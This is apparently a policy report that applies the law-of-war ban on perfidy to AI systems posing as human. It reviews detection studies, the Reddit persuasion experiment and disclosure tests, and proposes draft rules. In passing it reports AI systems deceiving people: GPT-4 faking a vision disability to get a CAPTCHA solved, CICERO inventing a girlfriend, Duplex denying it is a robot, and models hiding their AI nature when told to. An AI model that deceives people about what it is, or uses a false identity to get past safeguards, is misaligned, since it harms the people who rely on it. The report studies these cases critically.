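| **Exceptions** | Ruses; fighters who carry arms openly under Article 44(3) | Bots that disclose what they are | Customer service, limited game characters, simple voice assistants | Some hospital communications, regulated utilities, credit reporting, business lines | Obvious cases, authorised crime-fighting, pure research, military and security uses |
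| **Sanction** | None in the article; treacherous killing or wounding is a war crime under the Rome Statute | None in the section; possible unfair competition claims | Private suits for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the lower figure for smaller firms |

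## Does AI impersonation erode trust as false surrender does?

Most disclosure laws treat failing to disclose a machine as a wrong in itself. The perfidy rule more narrowly protects a few signals that stop working once enemies fake them too often. AI impersonation might erode trust in the same way, but that depends on how much faking a signal can withstand, and a white flag can withstand far less than a phone call.

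### How many fakes a signal can survive

A small model shows the difference. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the share of signals that are true. Anyone who honours a true signal gains B, anyone who honours a false one loses C, and anyone who ignores a signal gains and loses nothing. Honouring every signal then brings an average of pB − (1 − p)C, which is above zero only if

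p > C / (B + C)

Accepting a real surrender spares a soldier some fighting, so B might be 1, but accepting a false one may kill him, so C might be 9. The threshold is then 9/10, and he does better to stop trusting white flags once more than one in ten is false. Missing a real telephone call from a doctor or a child matters a good deal, so B might be 4, while answering a fake one wastes a minute, so C might be 1. The threshold falls to 1/5, and people keep answering until more than four in five calls are fake.

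If 90 men genuinely surrender, eleven false surrenders are enough to push the share of genuine ones below the soldier's threshold. For 100 genuine telephone calls, it takes more than 400 fake ones to push the share below the corresponding threshold. Destroying trust in the telephone therefore takes far more cheating than destroying trust in the white flag. In the Gulf War, false surrenders made Coalition troops more careful but didn't stop them from taking prisoners, which fits the model if false surrenders were rare.

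### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that honouring a signal is optional, but IHL obliges a soldier to accept a genuine surrender however many false ones he has met. It also counts only the receiver's gains and losses, though most of the benefit of an accepted surrender goes to the person who surrenders, just as a daughter stranded abroad gains more than her father when he answers her call. People who sensibly protect themselves can therefore stop honouring a signal even when doing so would still be well worth it for people as a whole.

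Nobody knows p, either. People guess it from experience and stories, and one frightening story can outweigh many ordinary calls. Someone who has stopped answering unknown numbers gets no further evidence, so the distrust can outlast the fakes that caused it. The share also changes with people's behavior. As fewer people answer, fraudsters earn less, which should discourage some of them, but honest callers also give up and text instead.

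Receivers can often check a signal before they act on it. Soldiers can order a man who signals surrender to drop his rifle and walk forward slowly, and a father who gets a call in his daughter's voice can hang up and dial her number. An easy check reduces C, so the signal remains useful despite many more fakes.

One experiment comes close to testing whether trust depends on the mix of true and false. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, presented as either human-written or AI-written. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. Humans had written every profile, so the distrust fell entirely on real people, as it does when nervous soldiers fire on a genuine surrender. But judging a rental profile is very different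 from judging a surrender in battle, and the experiment does not show at what point trust would collapse.

### Can people tell a machine from a person?

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73 per cent of the time. They picked GPT-4o, a baseline, 21 per cent of the time.

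The judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Researchers in Finland had expected their language and culture to make imitation harder.

People did better in two other studies. Human evaluators told AI agents from people with 72 per cent accuracy in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), and human judges of spoken dialogues reached about 73 per cent in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Style may explain part of this. The AI agents in the Turing Hotel wrote messages more than three times as long as the human ones, a difference that an operator could probably remove with one instruction. Software is not yet a good substitute for human judges. The nine AI models given the spoken test averaged 45 per cent, and the best reached 63 per cent.

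Cloned voices seem to be even harder to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners took a clone for the person it copied about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

Detection this weak barely helps in the model. Suppose a soldier hears offers of surrender over a loudspeaker and correctly identifies 60 per cent of real voices and 60 per cent of cloned ones. If he accepts only the offers that sound real, he can tolerate about one false offer in seven instead of one in ten, but he also turns away four in ten of the men who really want to surrender.

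Turing tests probably overstate how well people can spot a machine, because the judges know that one may be present. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested people who had no such warning. They were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. They told 22 participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One was in fact an AI agent, built to send its texts in bursts, add small typos and wait before replying.

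On the seventh day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent (roughly ten people) installed it for the AI and 18 per cent (roughly four) for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, and several remarked on how well it listened.

The sample was small and consisted mostly of people connected to one university, the human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. The study also had no group that knew about the AI, so it can't show how much of the result depended on the AI posing as human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this mainly to hindsight. It may also mean that the participants had noticed the clues but had no reason to think about them. If so, a warning would have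 given them a reason, but it would also have made them somewhat suspicious of the human partner.

### The experiment on Reddit

In the best-known field test of AI personas, researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The test ran from November 2024 to March 2025. According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them but did not tell the users or moderators about the test.

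404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* adds that the system tailored its arguments to users' Reddit histories.

Someone who posts an opinion on the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind. The Decoder counted 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, about one for every thirteen comments. According to the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the AI posts were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

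That comparison needs care because the researchers never published the results and the AI comments differed from ordinary ones in several ways: a model wrote them with information about the reader, a researcher checked them, and some included an invented biography. No account disclosed that it was an AI, so the deltas cannot be used to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the false identities.

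The reaction to the experiment is clearer than its result. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, calling the project "improper and highly unethical". The university said that the findings would not be published and that it was investigating. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said that the principal investigator had received a warning. Members had come to the forum to argue with people, and they objected to the deception whether or not it had changed anyone's mind.

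### Does it matter if people know?

Two experiments from 2019, when bots were much cruder, suggested that being honest about who is a bot has drawbacks. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and lied to the rest.

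Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did. When people knew they were dealing with a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which wiped out the advantage, and fifty rounds of good behaviour by the bot did not restore it. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made almost no difference.

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019) reports a field experiment on more than 6,200 customers, in which undisclosed chatbots making sales calls did as well as proficient workers. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. These customers were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

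That penalty may have shrunk. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on a sales agent that introduced itself to shoppers as an AI. On 20 websites with staffed chat, 11.26 per cent of visitors who talked to the agent bought or booked, against 11.20 per cent of those who talked to human staff. Tannenbaum's company makes the agent, and the figures cover only visitors who chose to chat, so they may leave out shoppers who dislike bots. Someone browsing a shop is also in a different mood from someone receiving a sales call.

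Labeling written arguments as AI-generated has done little to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups.

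Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) repeated the test with a live conversation in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the week before the European disclosure duty took effect, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
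| The AI label plus the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim | 6.3 points |

In the experiment, learning what the chatbot was trying to do halved its influence, while a notice that it was an AI had no measurable effect. However, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, already thought they had talked to an AI. The result shows that a label adds little for people who know they are talking to an AI, but not what happens when someone who thinks they are talking to a human learns the truth.

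Other results mostly agree. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a basic AI notice did not change any of participants' views of a flattering chatbot. Explicit warnings about its flattery lowered their trust in it but did little to stop them from taking its advice. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no sign that presenting the AI as a human expert made its arguments against conspiracy theories less persuasive.

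There are exceptions. In an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, summarised in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracies more when people thought it was human. Participants in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* judged a chatbot less neutral when it was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. Pictures also differ from text. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the posts' claims by a modest 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

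These findings may be more consistent than they seem. A reader can weigh an argument about college athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma has to predict what the partner will do next, and a lonely person on WhatsApp has to judge whether a friend cares. Whether the speaker is human probably matters more when people have to rely on the speaker than when they can judge what was said on its own.

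Disclosing AI use can still reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites thirteen experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found this effect, even where disclosure was mandatory. When only some posts carry a warning, readers also find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If honest operators label their bots and fraudsters do not, the labels could make the fraudsters more convincing.

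### Asking the machine

A person who is unsure whether they are talking to a human can ask, as a sentry challenges a stranger, but this works only if machines tell the truth. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of the question to six text models. When their instructions described a helpful assistant, most of the models admitted to being AI almost every time. When the instructions gave them a character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most admitted it less than half the time. When the instructions forbade them to say so, the rate fell below 1.5 per cent for every model. Adding a rule that they must always disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed under 25 per cent.

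The UK AI Security Institute's larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions that 784 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke in five languages. When asked directly, 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and six speech models did so between 10 and 57 per cent of the time. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Adding one sentence that told the best-performing models never to say they were AI cut their disclosure rates to between 3 and 27 per cent.

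Suppose half of the strangers who message someone are machines. When asked, every human says they are human, and the machines admit to being AI 90 per cent of the time. About 91 per cent of those who do not admit to being AI are then human, so asking is useful. If the machines admit it only 3 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 51 per cent, which is barely better than the 50 per cent chance before asking.

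Many people never ask whether they are dealing with an AI. In the same research, only 31 per cent of responses put the question directly. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question might insult a real match. Of 503 British adults, 62.6 per cent said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. One of Gressel and colleagues' participants asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed his reply that he was typing between work projects.

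### Humanity, the claim or the scale

Some of the harm comes simply from an AI posing as human. The Reddit users had spent time talking candidly with people who did not exist, and they would have had a grievance even if every comment had been accurate. But if this deception explained most of the damage, labelling AI messages as such should reduce their persuasiveness much more reliably than it does.

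The false claim made under the disguise explains more of the loss of trust than the disguise itself. Readers give a survivor's testimony more weight than an anonymous argument, and a fake survivor may lead them to doubt real survivors who post on the forum later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is consistent with this, since people resisted the chatbot when they learned its hidden purpose but not when they read that it was a machine. Humans can make the same false claims, as trafficked workers in scam compounds have for years.

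AI lets one operator tell more lies. In one scam operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of them worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Insiders said they had not automated more mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than AI. Tannenbaum puts the cost of an AI sales conversation at 1.8 per cent of a human one, but that comparison is with paid staff. A high volume of messages erodes trust in a signal only if the messages are false. A million calls that began by disclosing that the caller was a machine would be a nuisance, but they would not teach anyone to doubt a human voice.

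The number of fakes needed to destroy trust in a signal depends on how rare the true signal is. People receive so many genuine calls that fraudsters would need an enormous number of fake ones to make answering the phone pointless. But a family might get only one genuine call begging for emergency money in ten years. If the parents would give up their savings to rescue their daughter but no more than that, B equals C and the model's threshold is one half. Two fake calls in that time would reduce the share of true ones to a third, below the threshold. A cloned voice is therefore much more like a false white flag than a nuisance call, except that the parents can hang up and call their daughter back to check.

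## What would a perfidy-style rule on AI impersonation say?

A few fakes can ruin some signals but not others, so a rule on AI impersonation could protect a short list of vulnerable signals instead of banning every machine that passes for human. Articles 37 and 38 already work this way. They forbid armies from ever misusing a few signs, ban the betrayal of one kind of trust, and permit other ruses.

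Nobody seems to have proposed this structure for AI that poses as human in civilian life. The nearest argument is about war. Mamak and Kowalczewska's *Military robots should not look like a humans* (2023) argues that making a military robot resemble a civilian, a wounded person, a prisoner of war, or medical or religious staff would be perfidy, while making it resemble a soldier would in theory be a ruse. They oppose human-like military robots anyway, because soldiers already struggle to tell whom they may attack. Allen's *Deepfake Fight* applies the perfidy rule to deepfakes, but also only in armed conflict.

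Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) comes closest to a perfidy-style rule without relying on the law of war. It distinguishes robots that mislead people about the outside world, robots that fake an inner state they lack, and robots that hide an ability or state they have. Danaher doubts that faking an inner state is deception, and he treats hiding an ability or state as betrayal. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) addresses companies misleading AI instead. Under this policy, an AI company would reserve special tags for statements to its models that it promises are true, but could still mislead them with untagged statements in tests.

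### A military draft

Both drafts in this section are this report's own, and no government or organisation has proposed them. The military draft would apply in armed conflict:

1. *Reserved identities.* An AI system must not falsely present itself or anyone else as medical or religious personnel, as staff of the United Nations or a protected relief organisation, as a civilian calling for rescue, or as someone who is wounded, surrendering or negotiating a truce.
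2. *Betrayal.* It is prohibited to use an AI system to lead an adversary, or a machine acting for him, to rely on a false signal that IHL protects anyone, including the adversary himself, in order to kill, injure or capture. An operator who learns that a system is doing this and lets it continue also breaks the rule.
3. *Other disguises.* AI systems may otherwise pose as human and deceive the adversary, as long as they break no other rule of IHL.

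The word "human" appears only in the permission, because being human does not protect anyone from attack in war. The word "falsely" means that an AI system may arrange a real surrender under an invented officer's name.

The ban on using the reserved identities would apply even without intent or injury, like the existing ban on misusing the red cross. It would cover the voice in the cellar that only delays a patrol, which neither Article 37 nor Article 38 covers, and a defence agent that learns by itself to imitate the ICRC. The drawback is that a state could break the rule through a tactic nobody ordered, so a breach should make the state responsible without making anyone a war criminal.

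The draft's list includes civilians only when they call for rescue, because a ban on every civilian disguise would outlaw ordinary spying and most military malware, which has to blend into civilian networks. Under the draft, a robot dressed as a farmer would be allowed to watch a road but not to walk up to a patrol and shoot. The draft is therefore narrower than Mamak and Kowalczewska's position.

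The phrase "a machine acting for him" is based on functional reliance, the view that White, Kwik and Velenczei defend. Price would object that only people can be deceived. States that agree with Price could delete the phrase, and the rest of the draft would still work.

The draft's phrase "in order to" removes Article 37's requirement of a completed injury, so a false surrender would be a breach even if scouts discovered it in time. Corn wants the same change for perfidy in general. The draft also keeps Article 37's reference to capture, which the United States would probably resist.

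Ruses are already lawful, but a written permission would oblige a state to say publicly which AI disguises it considers lawful. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, has observed that there has been little open debate about whether the US military should use deepfakes at all.

### A civilian draft

The civilian draft would apply outside the fighting:

1. *Reserved identities.* No one may use an AI system to pose as, or falsely claim to act for, any of the following, to a person who could reasonably be taken in:
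   - a real person or organisation that has not agreed to it;
   - a member of the police, an emergency service, a relief organisation or a licensed profession;
   - someone in urgent need of help.
2. *Betrayal.* No one may use an AI system to pose as human in order to obtain money, private information, access to a computer system or a vote from people likely to rely on its being human. No one may use AI systems to pose as several independent people in a public discussion. Operators must ensure that their systems admit to being AI when someone sincerely asks.
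3. *Other disguises.* These rules do not forbid other disguises. The betrayal rule also does not apply to decoys that answer suspected fraudsters, or to undercover police work that a law authorises. Nothing here permits what another law forbids.

"No one" covers individuals and governments as well as companies, unlike most disclosure laws. "Could reasonably be taken in" excludes an obvious parody of a prime minister, and it means that nobody has to prove the victim believed the lie. A call that fakes a daughter's voice is therefore unlawful even if her father recognises the fake and hangs up.

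The phrase "falsely claim to act for" covers callers that admit to being artificial. A voice might say, "I'm an AI assistant calling for your daughter, who is in hospital and needs money." The voice is truthful about being an AI, but the daughter is at home. Disclosure would not be a defence under the draft, just as it is not one under Article 37.

Someone in urgent need of help is the closest civilian equivalent of a surrendering soldier. The listener must respond quickly, and honest callers suffer if people stop responding. A charity that raised money through live chats with an invented flood victim would break this rule even if it meant well and all the money reached real victims. That seems right, because real flood victims who later ask for help need to be believed.

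The words "likely to rely on its being human" limit the betrayal rule to one kind of trust, as "protection under the rules of international law" does in Article 37. A customer who buys boots from a chatbot called Megan relies on the price and the size, so the shop doesn't break the rule if it is honest about those. Someone who sends money to an online fiancé, however, relies on the fiancé being human.

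An early episode with OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how these words would apply. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases, describes how the model got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, by pretending to be a human with a vision disability. The model took no money and nobody was hurt, but the worker helped it through a barrier built to exclude machines. The draft would cover this as access to a computer system if an operator had the necessary purpose.

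If the system invented the lie on its own, the operator might lack that purpose. The duty to admit being an AI when a worker asks would still apply, because it does not depend on intent.

### Seven disguises under the two drafts

The military column assumes that one side in a war aims the disguise at enemy soldiers.

| Disguise | Military draft | Civilian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Character in a game | Allowed | Allowed |
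| Customer-service agent that denies being an AI | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Cloned voice of a relative asking for money | Allowed, unless it calls for rescue | Forbidden |
| Political persona | Allowed | Forbidden if it seeks votes or is part of a false crowd |
| Undercover police agent, or a spy in war | Allowed | Allowed with legal authority, except under a reserved identity |
| Decoy that wastes scammers' or attackers' time | Allowed | Allowed, except under a reserved identity |
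| False aid worker in a war zone | Forbidden | Forbidden |

**Game characters** are easy cases unless the player thinks the character is another human player. Meta's CICERO played the strategy game Diplomacy against people. *We need to talk about Cicero* recounts that the system dropped out briefly and then explained its absence by mentioning a girlfriend. The *AI Deception* survey argued that the lie may have helped CICERO by making it seem more like a human player.

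The civilian draft would allow CICERO's disguise, since no money was at stake, unless a player had sincerely asked whether it was a machine. The same disguise would breach the draft at an online poker table, because people who stake money there usually assume their opponents are human.

That leaves Diplomacy players with a fair complaint and no remedy. One answer is to ask for their consent beforehand. According to Scientific American, the researchers who tested disguised bots in the prisoner's dilemma suggested that the public could give general consent to occasional deception about bots, since asking before each conversation would spoil the effect. A gaming site could easily get this consent when people sign up, but a whole society could not, because many of those deceived would never have agreed.

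Google Duplex, an assistant that books appointments by telephone, is a real precedent for the customer-service agent. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) reports that Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot in tests by *The New York Times* in 2019. Under the draft rule, Duplex could lawfully use an accent and say "um", but it could not deny being a robot.

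Evasion is less clear-cut. In 2015 Apple's Siri answered the question "Are you a human?" with "I'm an assistant. That's all that matters." The draft requires the system to admit to being AI, so a joke like that would be a breach if the person really wanted to know. The word "sincerely" excludes questions asked in play, such as when a player in a detective story asks a suspect whether he is a robot.

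Stanford HAI raises a harder example, an AI crisis counsellor that can help only if the caller thinks it is human. If the system claims to be a licensed counsellor, the draft forbids this on two grounds. The ban might leave some callers worse off, but a caller who later learned that the counsellor was an AI might never ring a helpline again, and might tell others not to.

The cloned voice is the clearest breach, and asking for money makes it worse. The daughter's consent would not excuse the caller. If she let a friend clone her voice to trick her father out of his savings, the call would meet the consent requirement but would still fake an emergency. If the caller calmly asked for a loan in her voice, the betrayal rule would apply instead.

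**The political persona** is the hardest civilian case. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term for AI accounts that pass as ordinary users. Such an account might talk about football for a year before mentioning a ballot measure. The draft covers the whole year if the operator always intended to influence votes, but that intent would be hard to prove until the campaign began.

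A single invented person who argues well is also harder to condemn than a thousand. But if the persona falsely claims to be a nurse whose ward is closing, the list of reserved identities covers the post, whether or not a vote is involved.

**An undercover agent** could still use most of its tactics. An AI system working for the police could pose as an invented drug buyer and deny being a machine. It could not pose as a doctor, or take over an arrested dealer's account and write to his customers in his name without his consent. Police forces would object to the ban on impersonating dealers, since a seized account is a quick way into a network. A legislature could exempt this tactic, but every exemption would make it less safe to trust a message that appears to come from someone you know.

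The permission covers police work but not intelligence agencies or armed forces. A wider exception would let any state authorise its own campaigns of false personas in peacetime.

**The decoy** resembles a honeypot. The rule would let a bank's system play a confused pensioner for an hour, collect the fraudster's account numbers and deny being a bot when he became suspicious. It would not let the system claim to be having a heart attack, since that would use a reserved identity. The main risk is that the system mistakes a genuine customer for a fraudster and lies to someone who deserved an honest answer, so the bank would need good grounds for its suspicion.

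Posing as an aid worker is the only disguise that both drafts forbid. The list of reserved identities does not mention who hears the lie, so the military draft would even cover a false announcement of aid at a bridge, which CCDCOE did not class as perfidy.

### War allows deception by default

The strongest objection to the comparison is that the military draft permits six of the seven disguises (middle column of the table). That is sensible between armies, which expect each other to lie. *Deceit in War and Trade* compares wartime trickery with feints in sport, where players who cannot win by strength alone need to fool their opponents, and finds no moral problem in it. But that reasoning does not extend to a person answering the telephone at home, who has not agreed to take part in a contest.

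Copying Article 37 into civilian life could therefore leave people with less protection than they have now. A company that used undisclosed AI salespeople could argue that the legislature had approved them by permitting "other disguises." Even the civilian draft allows some things that current law forbids. From January 2027, AB 1609 would require a large business in California to tell customers that Megan is a chatbot, while the draft would require this only if somebody asked.

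The last sentence of the civilian draft leaves every stricter law in force, which deals with the legal part of this problem but not the political part. An industry that disliked disclosure laws might support a perfidy-style rule as a replacement for them, and legislators might find one short rule attractive. The objection is right about this risk, so the draft is safe only as an addition to existing law.

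The permission is also less necessary in civilian life. Soldiers need to know which tricks they may use, and Article 37(2) sets this out. In most civilian legal systems, people may already do whatever the law does not forbid. The useful parts of the civilian permission are the exceptions for decoys and police, so a legislature could keep those and delete the rest.

### Being human is not a legal status

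In war, a false claim to be human usually implies nothing about legal protection. Critics can say the same of civilian life, where nobody owes a stranger anything merely because the stranger is human.

A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, bases its answer on autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions. It borrows a test from medical consent, under which information is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it when deciding. The post argues that falsely believing one is talking to a human meets this test. It compares the mistake with the "hi mum" scam, in which fraudsters text from an unknown number and pretend to be the victim's child.

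The comparison is persuasive for a romance but weak for a parcel delivery. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum told Scientific American that people should be able to find out afterwards whether they had dealt with a bot, but that when she has a simple customer service question, she just wants the answer. Whether it matters that the other party is human depends on what the person is deciding. The betrayal rule tries to account for this through its test of whether people are likely to rely on the other party being human.

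The list of reserved identities does not depend on a theory of human status, because doctors, police officers and particular named people already have legal or social positions that others rely on. The list would survive even if a court rejected the idea that humanity deserves protection.

### Intent and harm are hard to prove

Corn and Watts both think Article 37 is too narrow, and a civilian rule that copied its intent and injury requirements would have the same problem.

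The drafts respond by requiring more proof only as the disguise becomes more ordinary. For an unauthorised clone of a real person's voice, a prosecutor would not have to prove motive or loss. An invented human might be harmless, so the prosecutor would have to prove what the operator wanted.

Some trials would still be difficult. An operator could say that a companion chatbot was meant to comfort people and that their gifts were a surprise. Written instructions would often reveal the operator's intent, since AI systems commonly work from them. But an operator could tell a system to maximise revenue and let it learn to profit from lonely users. Under the military draft, someone who learns of the tactic and lets it continue breaks the rule, and the civilian draft would be stronger if it had the same provision.

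The rule's wording would also be vague, and a small business could not be sure what "likely to rely" and "sincerely" meant until courts had interpreted them. Article 37 has the same weakness. It does not define "confidence", and nearly fifty years after its adoption lawyers still disagree about whether a machine can have it.

### One operator, thousands of disguises

One operator can use AI to repeat a deception thousands of times, and a rule that judges each instance separately might miss the combined damage.

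The worst version is a false crowd whose members lie only about being real people. Suppose a developer runs 400 accounts that all support a new car park, each giving accurate reasons. Readers may disagree with every argument and still conclude that the town wants a car park. Article 37 has no rule against false crowds, so the civilian draft adds a separate ban on posing as several independent people. The ban would have covered the dozens of accounts in the Reddit experiment, whether or not any of them sought money or votes.

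Scale can also help a prosecutor prove intent. Human con artists each have their own state of mind, but 10,000 AI personas may follow a single set of instructions. If those instructions tell every persona to ask for money after three weeks of affection, one document shows the purpose behind all 10,000.

### Four rival models

The rival approaches differ most over disguises that somebody might defend. The table shows how each approach, as described by its supporters or the law, would treat the seven cases. The disclosure column assumes a duty to disclose with the European exceptions.

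| Disguise | Counterfeit-people ban | Red flag law | Police-impersonation laws | Plain duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game character | Needs an exception | Needs a notice or an exception | Not covered | Allowed if obvious |
| Agent that denies being an AI | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Cloned relative | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden without a notice |
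| Political persona | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden without a notice |
| Undercover agent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered | Allowed with legal authority |
| Decoy for scammers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden, read literally |
| False aid worker | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden in civilian use without a notice; military use exempt |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI that passes for human with forged banknotes. In 2023 he called for a law against making "counterfeit people" or passing them along. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks, the hidden marks that would identify AI output, and wanted companies held liable when others misuse their products. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the same comparison that year, warning that trust would collapse if people could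 not tell real humans from fake ones. Fortune's *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail for letting AI bots* (2023) reports that he demanded prison terms.

In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, Marcus (2026) calls for the United States to adopt Dennett's proposal. He would also bar chatbots from using the first person and forbid deepfakes of living people made without their express consent, except for obvious parody and similar cases. He cites a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister.

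Motive should not matter much, as forged banknotes illustrate. Someone who spends a forged note in good faith still puts it into circulation, and every forgery makes people less willing to accept genuine notes. Dennett's model also covers the companies that build cloning tools, whereas both drafts cover only the people who use them. This helps the cloned relative, because the fraudster may be abroad while the company can be located.

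Counterfeit money has no equivalent of a lawful ruse, however, because nobody needs forged notes to write a novel, catch a criminal or waste a scammer's time. A forged note is also worthless to anyone who knows it is forged, whereas millions of people happily talk to chatbots they know are artificial. Dennett had long argued that it can be useful to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and wishes, and one Daily Nous reader wondered why people should not treat counterfeit people the same way. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions accepts that there are good reasons for concern but finds Dennett's case hard to reconstruct from his short essay.

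Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, models his proposed law on a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of motor vehicles. Under his proposal, designers should make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and each system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. He compares this with a Californian law that requires toy guns on public display to be clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers do not mistake them for real ones.

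Walsh's law handles CICERO and the poker bot better than the civilian draft, because players would know from the start that they were playing a machine. It also covers conversations between machines. If you send a bot to buy a car, Walsh wants the dealer's bot to identify itself, so that it cannot pose as a human salesman. And the law prevents accidents that involve no lie, since drivers might behave differently if they knew a nearby car was driving itself. Walsh thinks such cars should carry special plates or a flashing magenta light.

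Walsh's proposed law handles harmless disguise poorly. He concedes that AI posing as human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, might make better companions for the elderly. He also expects that society might repeal the law once AI became normal, as Britain dropped its red flag requirement in 1896. A warning about something unfamiliar could plausibly be repealed that way, but a ban on faking an emergency would have no reason to expire.

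Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) proposes that every talking AI identify itself by passing its voice through a ring modulator, an old audio effect that makes speech sound robotic. Unlike a spoken notice, the effect would work in any language and in a one-second clip. It would help most with honest customer-service agents. A fraudster would leave it out, and once people learned that machines sound robotic, his AI's unmodified voice might seem more human than before.

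Laws against impersonating police officers protect a particular role, not human identity in general. In England and Wales, the Police Act 1996 makes it an offence to impersonate an officer with intent to deceive, whether or not the victim loses anything. The US federal offence of impersonating a government officer also requires the offender to act in the pretended role or use it to demand or obtain something of value. The English offence resembles Article 38, while the US one is closer to Article 37.

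These laws don't cover the false aid worker, or the other six disguises as ordinarily performed. They work best against the fake officer who telephones to demand a fine. They apply equally to a person who uses a cloned voice and one who buys a uniform, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI. The civilian draft uses this approach for its reserved roles and adds relatives and strangers in distress, who have no uniform but whose voices anyone can now copy.

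A plain duty to disclose is the easiest rule for an honest company to follow, and it handles ordinary customer service better than the draft. The customer learns that she is dealing with a machine without having to ask, and the company does not have to guess whether she is relying on Megan being human. The duty fails when the machine admits what it is but lies about everything else, as in the call on behalf of a daughter in hospital.

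Stanford HAI proposed a narrower version, in which any autonomous AI would have to identify itself only on request, by producing a cryptographic token that also records who owns it. This would not interfere with fiction, and it would give the person who asks stronger evidence than the machine's own claim. Stanford HAI admits that hybrid systems, such as a human agent whose chatbot turns brief notes into fluent replies, would be hard to classify. It also foresees people pretending to be bots to avoid blame. Neither draft covers this, although a debt collector who threatened a family and then claimed to be a machine would be exploiting trust in much the same way.

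## Could such a rule be verified and enforced?

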